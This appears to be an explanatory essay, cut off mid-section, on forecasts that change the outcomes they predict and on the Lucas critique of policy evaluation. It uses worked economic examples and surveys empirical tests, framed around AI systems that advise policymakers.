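# Policy forecasts that change the behavior they predict, and what this means for AI advisors

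## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it predicts?

Governments act on forecasts of things such as infections, tax revenue and unemployment. Such a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because officials and citizens who learn of it may behave differently. Economists have discussed this problem since the 1920s, sociologists took it up soon afterwards, and machine-learning researchers have studied it since about 2020 under the name "performative prediction". It arises in the same way when the forecaster is an AI system.

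Suppose an epidemiologist warns a health ministry that infections will surge within a month. The ministry orders people to keep their distance from one another, and the surge does not come. The hospitals may be quiet only because the ministry believed the warning, but critics will cite the quiet hospitals as evidence that the restrictions were needless. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use a Covid-19 forecast of this kind as their example of a prophecy that causes its own failure in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

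A performative forecast is a forecast that causally affects the outcome it is about. It is self-fulfilling if it helps to make itself true, and self-defeating if it helps to make itself false. Philosophers once used a stricter definition, which required that publishing a prediction be enough to turn it from false to true or from true to false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objects that this excludes any prediction in which chance plays even a small part. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favor Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith needs all ten coins, and the chance of a Jones victory has risen from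 about 0.1% to about 99.9%. The prediction did not guarantee the result, but it would be odd to deny that it was self-fulfilling.

If a forecast counts as performative whenever it changes the probability of an outcome, a single outcome can't show whether it was performative. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how a high public probability can make a front-runner's supporters complacent and motivate the other side. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may have contributed to the loss. The forecast may also have been mistaken, or neither may be true, since an event with an 85% chance fails to happen 15% of the time even when nobody reacts to the forecast.

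Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, proposes a test that relies less on guesses about what would have happened if nobody had reacted to a forecast. The test compares a theory's earlier predictions, which nobody reacted to, with later ones that people believed and acted on. If the earlier predictions came true and the later ones failed, that supports the suspicion of a self-defeating effect. If the earlier ones failed too, the theory was probably just bad. The test needs a track record, which does not exist for a new virus, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Even so, it provides more evidence than most arguments about failed forecasts have.

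### Stars, banks and wheat

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, put the problem at the center of a 1928 book on economic forecasting. According to *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010), he argued that an astronomer's prediction does not affect the movement of the stars, whereas an economist's prediction can change economic events. Consumers who hear the prediction form expectations and react, and their reactions falsify it. In a passage quoted in *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), he wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Unlike some of his other objections to forecasting, such as that economic data were too few and too unlike one another for statistical inference, this one did not depend on the quality of the data. He compared the forecaster to Sherlock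 Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, and thought that adding more people only made the problem worse.

People's reactions can, however, make a forecast either less or more accurate, so Morgenstern's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and traffic increases. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Economists also showed in 1954 that, under certain conditions, a public forecast can come true despite the reactions to it.

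The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of forecasts that make themselves come true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells an invented story, set in 1932, of a flourishing bank that is rumored to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank, which would otherwise have survived for years, collapses. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

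Merton's parable doesn't show how often this happens, but he also described a real case. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs except those offered by employers whose workers were on strike. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. That change fits the explanation that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and it is hard to explain if the unionists' belief had simply been an accurate observation.

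Merton's definition requires the forecast to be false at first, which is narrower than necessary. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace, described the industry correctly before the industry adopted it as a schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore as later saying that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. The definition used above therefore leaves open whether the forecast would have come true anyway. The same work warns that AI forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, attracting money and talent when they are optimistic and putting off investors when they are not. Other writers have renamed or rediscovered the idea several times; *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook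 chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among the variants.

A forecast can change what it predicts if anyone who believes it has a way to affect the outcome, as someone does for most matters of public policy. Morgenstern and Merton both thought this could happen with social events but not natural ones. Merton observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Harel shows that a forecast can change some natural events too. Suppose physicists correctly calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer who believes them invents one that does. Snow leopards are a more realistic example. Some decades ago many zoologists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation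 of Nature stopped classing it as endangered.

A self-fulfilling forecast also distorts the evidence about the forecaster. Merton complained that the false prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along, and Kopec calculates how misleading such proof can be. Three voters choose between candidates X and Y by flipping coins. An analyst has a theory that the first voter will choose X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a victory for X favors the theory by 3 to 1. If the analyst instead announces the prediction and this persuades the second voter to choose X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the same victory favors the theory by only 2 to 1. With other reactions the ratio can rise to 4, or fall to 3/4, where a correct prediction counts against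 the theory. If the announcement alone is enough to cause a result that would not otherwise have occurred, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way. Evaluators can allow for this only if they know how people reacted to the forecast, and they seldom have that information.

### Two channels

A forecast can reach an outcome by two routes:

- **Policy channel:** forecast → policy → behavior → outcome.
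- **Publication channel:** forecast → beliefs → behavior → outcome.

In the policy channel, a forecast leads officials to adopt a policy, and the policy changes what people do, as in the epidemic at the start. In the publication channel, people learn of the forecast and change their behavior without waiting for the government. In a standard example, which Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never appears.

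The two routes can interact. Citizens can infer something about the ministry's expectations from a lockdown order, so policy also affects beliefs. And a citizen who reads an alarming forecast may act on the policy they expect to follow, for instance by shopping before the shops close.

A secret forecast can still change the outcome it predicts. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no causal power. But a forecast that only the health minister has seen is private just in the sense that the public does not know of it. If the minister acts on it, it changes the outcome of the epidemic, even if no citizen has heard the number. Secrecy only keeps the public from reacting to the forecast, and it does that imperfectly if people can infer the forecast from the policy.

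Medicine offers cleaner examples because the patient often never learns of the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the machine-learning research, contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will soon return. A high estimate leads staff to arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient at home. The other estimates the risk of death. A high estimate may persuade doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In both cases, the decision-maker's response to the estimate determines whether the prediction defeats or fulfills itself. Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous because the model will look accurate in the hospital's records.

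The same holds for economic policy. ZEW's *Predicting the Future* points out that a recession forecast may confirm or disprove itself, depending on the measures that follow. A finance ministry may avert the downturn by spending more in response, or deepen it by cutting its budget for fear of falling revenue. So to tell whether a forecast will defeat itself, one has to know how the people who receive it will respond.

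### Three questions in one

Much of the quarrel over the epidemiologist's warning comes from running together three questions:

1. What will happen?
2. What would happen under each policy?
3. What will happen once this forecast is known?

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose there will be 10,000 infections a week with no restrictions and 2,000 with distancing. Together, these figures are a conditional forecast, which predicts what would happen under each action or policy rule that might be chosen. To predict what will happen, the forecaster also has to guess what the ministry will do. If past conduct suggests a 90% chance of distancing, the expected number is 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 2,800. The forecaster reports this number, but it turns out that the ministry imposes distancing only when the forecast is above 5,000, so it does nothing and infections reach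 10,000. Had the forecaster reported 10,000, the ministry would have acted and infections would have been 2,000. The outcome depends on the number reported, and in this example any number the forecaster reports will be wrong.

The surge never came, so the epidemiologist's warning was false as a forecast of what would happen, but it may well have been right about what would have happened if the ministry had done nothing. For this reason, *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends wording forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ...". This makes the claim clearer but no easier to check, because no one can observe what would have happened without the ministry's action.

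### Rules, patterns and targets

A policy rule is a stable, known pattern by which a government acts as conditions change. For example, everyone may know that a ministry will impose distancing whenever projected infections pass 5,000 a week. People can plan around such a rule, but not around a single surprise action, such as closing bars one Friday.

Forecasters usually work from past data, and they often rely on reduced-form relationships, which are statistical patterns that are not assumed to hold after policy changes. Suppose that restaurant bookings have fallen by a tenth every time infections doubled, during a period when diners had to look after themselves. Under a new rule that promises early government action, diners might stay calm for longer, or they might cancel sooner because they expect closures. A structural parameter, such as a taste or a technology, is supposed to stay the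 same when policy changes. The chance of catching the virus during an hour in a closed room with an infected person is a fair candidate, but how much people mind spending an evening at home is a more doubtful one. The economist Robert Lucas argued that reduced-form relationships shift when policy rules change because people's decision rules shift, an argument known as the Lucas critique.

Goodhart's law, which sounds similar, concerns measures that people have a reason to manipulate, and it doesn't require a forecast. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once an authority makes it a target. For example, if a government judges hospitals by how many patients wait more than four hours, managers will find ways to end the recorded wait that don't help the patients. *Save 2050* applies the name to predictions that fail because people respond to them. The name fits if an agency turns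 the predicted figure into a target and people start to manipulate it, but in the epidemic nobody was trying to hit a number or to falsify one.

### AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations policymakers use. The term includes a machine-learning model that projects hospital admissions for a health ministry, and a general chatbot if a minister's aide asks it how a rent cap would affect the housing supply. It excludes video recommenders, whose predictions take effect without a policymaker acting on them, and systems that set policy without a human decision.

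An AI advisor's forecasts affect outcomes through the policy channel by design, since officials consult it so they can act on its answers. The forecasts may also affect outcomes through the publication channel, even if officials keep the answers private. A landlord can ask the same chatbot the minister's question, get much the same forecast, and sell the flat before the rent cap becomes law.

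## Why do relationships measured under one policy fail under another?

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that a model's accurate short-term forecasts are no reason to trust its predictions about a new policy. The large statistical models that economists used to advise governments were good at forecasting the next few quarters, and by the early 1970s most of them implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that simulations of new policies on these models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the policies' effects. He was generalizing an argument that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made in the late 1960s about inflation and unemployment.

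### A trade-off that fades with use

The models' trade-off came from the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which wages and prices rose faster when unemployment was low. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, notes that A. W. Phillips called his policy conclusions tentative. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, who offered an American version in 1960 as a "menu of choice", warned that policy in the next few years might shift the curve.

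Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, explained why the link between higher inflation and lower unemployment would fail if a central bank relied on it. Suppose the bank wants unemployment of 3%, but the "natural rate", where the labor market would settle by itself, is higher. The bank creates money faster and spending rises. Prices go up sooner than wages, so labor becomes cheaper for employers and they hire more. Workers accept the jobs because they still judge the wages by the old prices. Once they notice that prices have risen, they demand higher wages, labor stops being cheap, and unemployment goes back up. The bank can hold it at 3% only by producing more inflation than people expect, year after year. In Friedman's words, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." He guessed that the initial effect would last two to five years and that full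 adjustment would take a couple of decades.

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had already put much the same idea into a formal model. In its simplest form,

inflation = expected inflation + a × (u* − u),

where u is the unemployment rate, u* is the rate at which inflation turns out as people expected, and a measures how strongly a tight labor market pushes up prices. Suppose that u* is 5%, a is 1, and people expect whatever inflation they saw last year, starting from zero. If the government holds unemployment at 3%, inflation is 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 10% in the fifth. An economist who had fitted the curve while everyone expected stable prices would have promised 3% unemployment at a steady 2% inflation. Phelps thought this was also why the curve had looked stable: expected inflation had varied only within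 a small range.

Friedman's example of a country outside that range was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government cut inflation to about 45%, unemployment rose sharply because wages were still going up in line with the old rate. On a fixed Phillips curve, 45% inflation would have meant an extraordinary boom.

Early tests of the argument seemed to show that it was only partly right. In 1970 Robert Gordon estimated that an extra point of expected inflation added only 0.45 points to actual inflation, which would leave a permanent trade-off, though a worse one than the original curve implied. But nobody had measured what people expected. Gordon and others had calculated it from past inflation, using weights that added up to one, which assumes people thought any rise in inflation would last. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run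 Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, explain the error. In the data, inflation tended to fall back after a rise. Suppose that 45% of a rise usually survived into the next year, and that people knew it. They would then expect 0.45 points of inflation for each point of the rise. A regression on past inflation would give a coefficient of 0.45 even if wages and prices responded fully to what people expected. And if the government tried to exploit the apparent trade-off by keeping inflation high, people would stop expecting it to fall back, and the coefficient would rise to one.

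### What the standard method takes for granted

Lucas thought the same thing could go wrong with almost any equation in the models. He began by writing down the method that economists used to evaluate policies, which he traced to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output, prices and employment; x is the set of outside influences, including policies such as tax rates; ε is a random shock; and θ is a set of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. The formula F combines them into next period's state. Economists chose F and estimated θ from past data. They then fed in different future paths for x and took the one that gave the best results as the best policy.

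The comparison makes sense only if F and θ stay the same whichever path the government chooses. Lucas denied that they would. The equations summarize decisions that people made based on their expectations, and people who expect different taxes or prices decide differently. An economist who keeps θ fixed while changing the policy assumes that people will still expect the old policy.

Thomas Sargent, who developed many of these ideas alongside Lucas, used an example from American football that Hall and Sargent retell. The attacking team has four attempts, or "downs", to move the ball far enough to keep it. Teams often use the fourth to kick the ball far away (a "punt"), but they almost never punt on the third. If the league cut the downs to three, punts on third down would become common. A statistician who only counted punts in four-down games could not predict this, however much data they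 had, but any fan could, because fans know what the teams are trying to do.

Lucas's objection therefore holds even if economists know the old θ exactly, because the policy changes it. More data from the old regime only improves the estimate of the old value. The problem extends beyond the equations of the 1970s. *Predictive economics* (2025), a review of machine learning in economics, warns that models which ignore structural relationships may fail under a new regime, particularly if people adapt strategically.

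Lucas claimed little originality for the point. He said that it was implicit in the work of Friedman, John Muth and, still earlier, Frank Knight, and that founders of econometrics such as Jacob Marschak and Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, a history of how economists have read Lucas's paper, Sergi goes back to 1938, when Ragnar Frisch objected that the relationships in a model Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations would not survive a change in policy. On Sergi's account, Lucas added the explanation that the parameters were unstable because economists had not derived them from the decisions of people who look ahead.

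### Why a good forecaster can be a bad guide to policy

If F and θ were fixed, accurate short-term forecasts would be good evidence that a model could evaluate policies. Consistently small quarterly errors would mean that the economist had found the right F and θ and that the shocks were small, so long simulations would be reliable too.

Lucas noticed that the forecasters of his day did not act as if θ were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data would always help if θ were fixed. They also kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error. These practices improved their forecasts, and Lucas did not criticize them. But because the forecasters kept making these adjustments, their success was no evidence for the fixed structure that the policy simulations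 depended on.

Lucas proposed that forecasters were tracking parameters that changed over time. In a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, the parameters, θ, take a small random step each period. Suppose the typical step for one parameter is 0.01 a quarter. A forecaster who updates the estimate every quarter stays close to the true value. Over 100 quarters, the typical drift is 0.1, because random steps accumulate with the square root of time, and it keeps growing without limit. Someone simulating a policy over decades has no future data with which to update the estimate. Lucas also suspected that some of the drift came from people adjusting to changes in policy rather than from chance.

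*Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) describes an imaginary economy in which output at first depends only on the exchange rate. Then, without the forecaster knowing, output comes to depend only on the interest rate. After the switch, a crude rule that next period's output will equal this period's can give less biased forecasts than a model containing the true cause. Yet the rule is useless to a central bank, since it implies that changing the interest rate does nothing. The paper also imagines a finance minister who is alarmed by the best available forecast and announces a major new policy. If the forecast came from such a rule, it would not change after the announcement, and nobody would believe it.

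They also argue the converse, which they call almost the opposite of Lucas's critique. A model of the tax and benefit system may correctly predict how much more revenue a higher tax rate would raise than the present rate, yet forecast next year's revenue badly because consumer spending unexpectedly collapsed. That error is no reason to ignore the model on taxes. So if an AI advisor made accurate forecasts while policy stayed the same, its record is little evidence of whether it can compare a new policy with the old one. A poor record doesn't settle the question either, unless one knows why the forecasts failed.

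### Consumption: a lasting rise in income

Lucas supported the general argument with three examples, each built on an equation that economists of the time used. The first is Friedman's theory of household spending, in which households spend a fraction k of their permanent income, the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the varying income they expect. Households have to forecast their future income to work out their permanent income.

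Muth had shown how they should do this if income is the sum of a lasting part, which wanders up and down over time, and a temporary part, which is different every period. A household can't tell the two apart, so its best forecast is an average of present and past incomes in which older incomes count for less. With λ as the factor by which the weight shrinks for each period further back, and β as the factor by which the household discounts income one period ahead, consumption is

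cₜ = k(1 − β)yₜ + kβ(1 − λ)(yₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + λ²yₜ₋₂ + …),

plus a random term, where y is now the household's income. The first part reflects the income that has just arrived, and the second reflects the future income that the household forecasts from its past. An economist with enough data could discover this equation by trial and error, and it would forecast well.

Now the government promises the household an extra amount x every period, forever. The household doesn't need to infer anything from past income, because it knows the payment is permanent. Its permanent income rises by x and its spending rises by kx at once. The fitted equation, however, treats the first payment like any other rise in income, most of which might be temporary. It predicts an increase of only

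kx[(1 − β) + β(1 − λ)].

With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.7, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335. If k is 0.9 and the payment is $100, the household spends an extra $90 in the first period, but the equation predicts about $30.

In this case the error shrinks as the payments enter the record of past income. The equation predicts 53% of the true effect in the second period, 84% in the fifth and 97% in the tenth. But Lucas showed that such equations can also be wrong in the long run. If the extra payment grows by 2% a period and the household knows it will, the same values of β and λ imply that the prediction settles at about 59% of the true effect, because the household takes future growth into account and the equation uses only past income.

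A policy can also change the equation without changing average income. Suppose the government adds a random amount, positive or negative, to income each period, and everyone knows it. Current income then predicts future income less reliably, so households should respond less to each change in it. If this doubles the variance of temporary income, λ rises from 0.7 to about 0.78 under Muth's formula, and the household immediately spends about 24 cents of an unexplained extra dollar, instead of the 30 cents it used to spend and the old equation would still predict.

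Someone who knows how the household makes its forecasts and what it has been told can avoid all these errors. If the government surprises or misleads households, their behavior becomes hard to predict, and Lucas accepted that governments sometimes succeed in doing so. But this difficulty is no reason to think the old equation would be right.

### Investment: why a temporary tax credit does more

In the first example, the fitted equation predicted too small a response to a permanent change. The second example concerns a temporary change in the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits affect investment, in work that Lucas called the state of the art at its best. They assumed that firms regard any change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want to use a credit to fight a recession, and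 they then intend firms to know it is temporary and buy equipment sooner.

Suppose a machine costs $100, the interest rate r is 14% a year, and the machine wears out at a rate δ of 15% a year. After a year, a firm that buys the machine has given up $114, including interest, and has a machine worth $85. Using the machine for a year therefore costs $29.

A permanent 10% credit reduces the purchase price to $90, or $102.60 with interest. But next year new machines will still cost everyone $90, so the remaining 85% of this one will be worth only $76.50. The yearly cost is $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

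If the credit lasts for this year only, the firm still pays $102.60, but the remaining 85% of the machine will be worth the full $85 next year because the discount will have ended. The yearly cost is $17.60, a saving of $11.40. The firm gets the discount without the loss in resale value, so it has a much stronger reason to buy now.

Firms that have seen credits come and go will also wait for the next one. If a firm is sure that a credit will return next year, a machine bought today at full price will lose value when it does. The cost of using it is $114 − $76.50 = $37.50. Lucas calculated how much difference it makes to switch the credit on in an economy where firms know how often this happens. If q is the chance of a credit next year when there is none now, and p is the chance when there is one now, a credit of size Ψ lowers the yearly cost per dollar of equipment by

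Ψ[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)].

For a permanent credit that nobody expected, q = 0 and p = 1, so the formula reduces to Ψ(r + δ). The table applies the formula to the $100 machine.

| How firms expect the credit to behave | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Saving | Compared with permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
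| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

In Lucas's model, each dollar off the yearly cost of equipment increases firms' demand for it by the same amount, so the ratios apply to investment as well. The same 10% credit can therefore have four and a half or nearly seven times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would predict. A tax on profits would scale all the savings equally, so it wouldn't change these ratios.

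The exact ratios depend on the assumption that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought the 4.5 figure would be somewhat lower with more realistic delays. The direction of the error matters more. Households spend less of a temporary gain than of a permanent one, but firms respond more to a temporary credit than to a permanent one. So no general correction to a fitted equation can account for expectations. If a minister asks an AI advisor what a 10% credit would do, the answer also depends on how long firms expect the credit to last.

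### Inflation and output: when sellers misread prices

The third example returns to the Phillips curve and derives it from sellers' decisions. The same good is sold in many separate markets, and each seller sees the price in one of them. A seller would like to produce more if that price is high compared with prices elsewhere, because the money from each sale then buys more. If all prices have risen together, the seller gains nothing by producing more. The seller can't see the other prices and has to guess whether the price has risen in one market or in all of them.

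The best guess depends on how much each kind of price movement usually varies. Let σ² be the variance of surprises in the general price level and τ² the variance of differences between markets. When a local price is higher than expected, the share of the surprise that the seller should put down to the local market is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here θ is a single number between 0 and 1. In the general framework, Lucas uses the same letter for all the parameters of a model.

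If τ² and σ² are both 1, θ is 0.5, so a seller who sees a price 10% higher than expected treats 5 percentage points of the increase as a real gain. If monetary policy becomes more erratic and σ² rises to 4, θ falls to 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The seller then treats only 2 percentage points of the same surprise as real, because sellers have learned that a high price is usually just inflation.

Adding up all the markets gives

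output above normal = θγ × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where γ measures how willing sellers are to produce more when they think their relative price has risen. Suppose that γ is 1, θ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so that sellers expect 2%. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year of no inflation it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years will find a dependable line, with half a percent more output for every point of inflation.

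The government then decides to run inflation at 6%, where the line predicts output 2% above normal every year. Once sellers expect 6%, the whole line shifts, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%. If the government has also made inflation more erratic in the process, raising σ² from 1 to 4, the line is flatter too, and a surprise of four points raises output by 0.8% instead of 2%. The sellers' tastes and technology haven't changed, and neither has γ.

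Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that Lucas's example proves much less than it seems to. Lucas assumes a single good and markets that always clear, and the only error he allows is that sellers misjudge the general price level. In a richer model, extra sales in one market would raise spending in others, and inflation might affect output in ways that expectations do not cancel. Glasner compares the argument to showing that one triangle has equal sides and concluding that all triangles do. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the example to prove that steady inflation can never affect output. But Lucas's critique is only that a stable pattern in past data does not show that a policy can exploit the pattern, and a single counterexample is enough to establish that.

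### Policies that people understand

Lucas did think that economists could forecast the effects of some policies. He suggested replacing the arbitrary path of x with a policy rule, and letting the parameters of behavior depend on that rule:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here λ stands for the numbers that describe the rule, such as the level of unemployment at which a tax credit begins, and no longer has anything to do with past incomes. η is a random departure from the rule, and θ is again the full list of behavioral parameters. A change of policy is now a change in λ, which alters both how the government acts and how people respond to whatever happens. The economist has to find out how θ depends on λ.

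If history contains only one rule, the data can't show this directly. But in the consumption example, an economist who knows k and β, and assumes that households forecast sensibly (the assumption of "rational expectations", which Lucas took from Muth), can calculate how they would behave under an untried rule. This works only if k and β are structural parameters, which don't change when the rule does. Many later modelers have assumed they are structural whenever they derive an equation from individual decisions. Sergi points out that Lucas did not, since he and Sargent wrote in 1979 that whether a model is structural "is an empirical, not a theoretical" question. Vansteenberghe adds that data from a single policy regime cannot answer it.

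The method also requires people to know the rule. If the law says that a credit begins whenever unemployment passes 7%, firms can estimate how often it will apply, and an economist can estimate what firms will do. If officials instead make a series of decisions with no announced pattern, firms learn the policy only gradually and may mistake much of it for noise. Lucas thought nobody could forecast their response to that, with existing or future models. He argued that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both have the same idea of what the policy is, and he denied that he was assuming people had unnatural powers to see through a government's plans.

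Some economists hoped to avoid the problem by forecasting only a few quarters ahead, before people had time to adjust. Lucas answered that people can adjust immediately. When a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households know their income will recover, so they keep up their spending and save less. The share of after-tax income they spend rises at once, and a forecast based on the old share underestimates their spending in the first quarter.

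None of this shows that governments do better by following rules. Lucas conceded that a gifted official free to use their own judgment might outperform any rule, but thought that no one could establish this in advance from data. Even the credit that Hall and Jorgenson had studied, which the United States introduced in 1962, was difficult to assess, because it was new and an economist would have to work out what firms at the time believed about when it would end. Lucas concluded that governments that want to know how citizens will respond to a policy must take them "into their confidence".

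## How often does this failure show up in economic data?

Lucas showed that a change in policy can alter the relationships economists estimate from past data, but not how large these shifts usually are. Economists who looked for such shifts often found little. Some of the policy changes they studied had small effects, and some of their tests would have missed large shifts.

### The Keynesian replies

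The economists whose models Lucas attacked asked early on how much his argument mattered in practice. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes two generations of replies. Older Keynesians such as Franco Modigliani and Robert Solow accepted that policy could change behavior, but thought Lucas's side had to prove that the effect was important. Modigliani called his own objection "not one of principles, but of applications". Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly.

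Younger Keynesians, including Alan Blinder, Robert Gordon and Olivier Blanchard, tested their equations and reported that the equations had stayed stable. In October 1979, the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it ran monetary policy to bring inflation down, which provided a good test. If workers and firms had adjusted their expectations at once, inflation should have fallen faster than the old Phillips curve predicted. Blanchard looked for such a break from the curve and found no clear sign of one.

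These economists blamed supply shocks for the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. A jump in the price of oil raises firms' costs, which pushes up prices and reduces output, so an economist can add oil prices to the old equation and keep the rest unchanged. Lucas's account also fits the decade, so economists needed to find a date when policy changed and check whether the estimated relationship changed with it.

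### Testing for a break

The main test uses two equations, one for how a policy variable moves and one for how people behave. The policy variable is "super exogenous" if economists can estimate the behavioral equation without modeling how policy is made, and that equation stays the same when policymaking changes.

Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains the logic with a small model:

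price level = α × expected price level next period + β × money supply

The money supply and the price level are both measured as percentages above or below normal. If a fraction μ of any departure of the money supply from normal lasts into the next period, and people know this, the price level equals β/(1 − αμ) times the money supply. If α and β are 0.5 and μ is 0.9, a money supply 1% above normal raises prices by 0.91%. If the central bank changes its rule so that μ is 0.5, the effect falls to 0.67%, because people expect the extra money to disappear sooner. A break in the money equation should therefore come with a break in the price equation.

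In 1992, Carlo Favero and David Hendry looked for a pair of breaks like this in British data and found only one. The process behind the money supply had shifted, but a single equation for how much money people wanted to hold fitted the whole period. That equation included expected inflation, so a change in how people forecast inflation should have changed it. Favero and Hendry concluded that people did not have rational expectations.

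Other studies reached similar results. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one gave. They found virtually no evidence supporting the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular relationships. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, concluded more cautiously from the same review that few people had tested the critique carefully.

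Farmer accepts Favero and Hendry's finding for the sake of argument but not their conclusion. People may use rules of thumb for a while after a policy changes and revise them only as they see the results. Or the economy may have many possible paths that are all consistent with rational expectations, which happens in this model when αμ is above 1. In that case, the equation linking next period's price to today's price and money contains α and β but not μ, so a new policy rule leaves it unchanged even though everyone looks ahead. Slow revision of rules of thumb is the more worrying possibility for a government, because a delayed reaction can still undo the policy.

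### 1914 and the end of Bretton Woods

The clearest evidence for the critique comes from changes in the whole monetary system. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable and statistically significant shifts in wage equations when the process behind inflation changed. The two main shifts came in 1914, when countries abandoned the classical gold standard, and in the late 1960s, when the Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, began to break down.

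Inflation became more persistent with each shift, which gave workers and employers more reason to build last year's inflation into wages, as in Hall and Sargent's account of Gordon's estimate. The outbreak of war in 1914 could also have changed how employers set wages, as could the end of the gold standard. But the second shift did not coincide with a world war, which makes the monetary explanation more convincing.

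### Would the tests notice?

In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) applied the test to artificial data from a model economy in which the critique was true and quantitatively important. The test could not detect it in samples as short as those economists usually have. This suggests that many of the negative findings are weak evidence on whether behavior had changed.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's model economy did not behave much like a real one, and ran a simulation with models and policy rules estimated from US data. He generated 120 quarters of data under an early rule and 120 under a later one. In one pair of rules, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79, and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. The people in the simulation looked ahead and understood both rules.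 Rudebusch then fitted the kind of model Lucas warned against, one that used only past values, and applied a Chow test, which checks whether separate coefficients for the two halves of the data fit much better than one set for the whole. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

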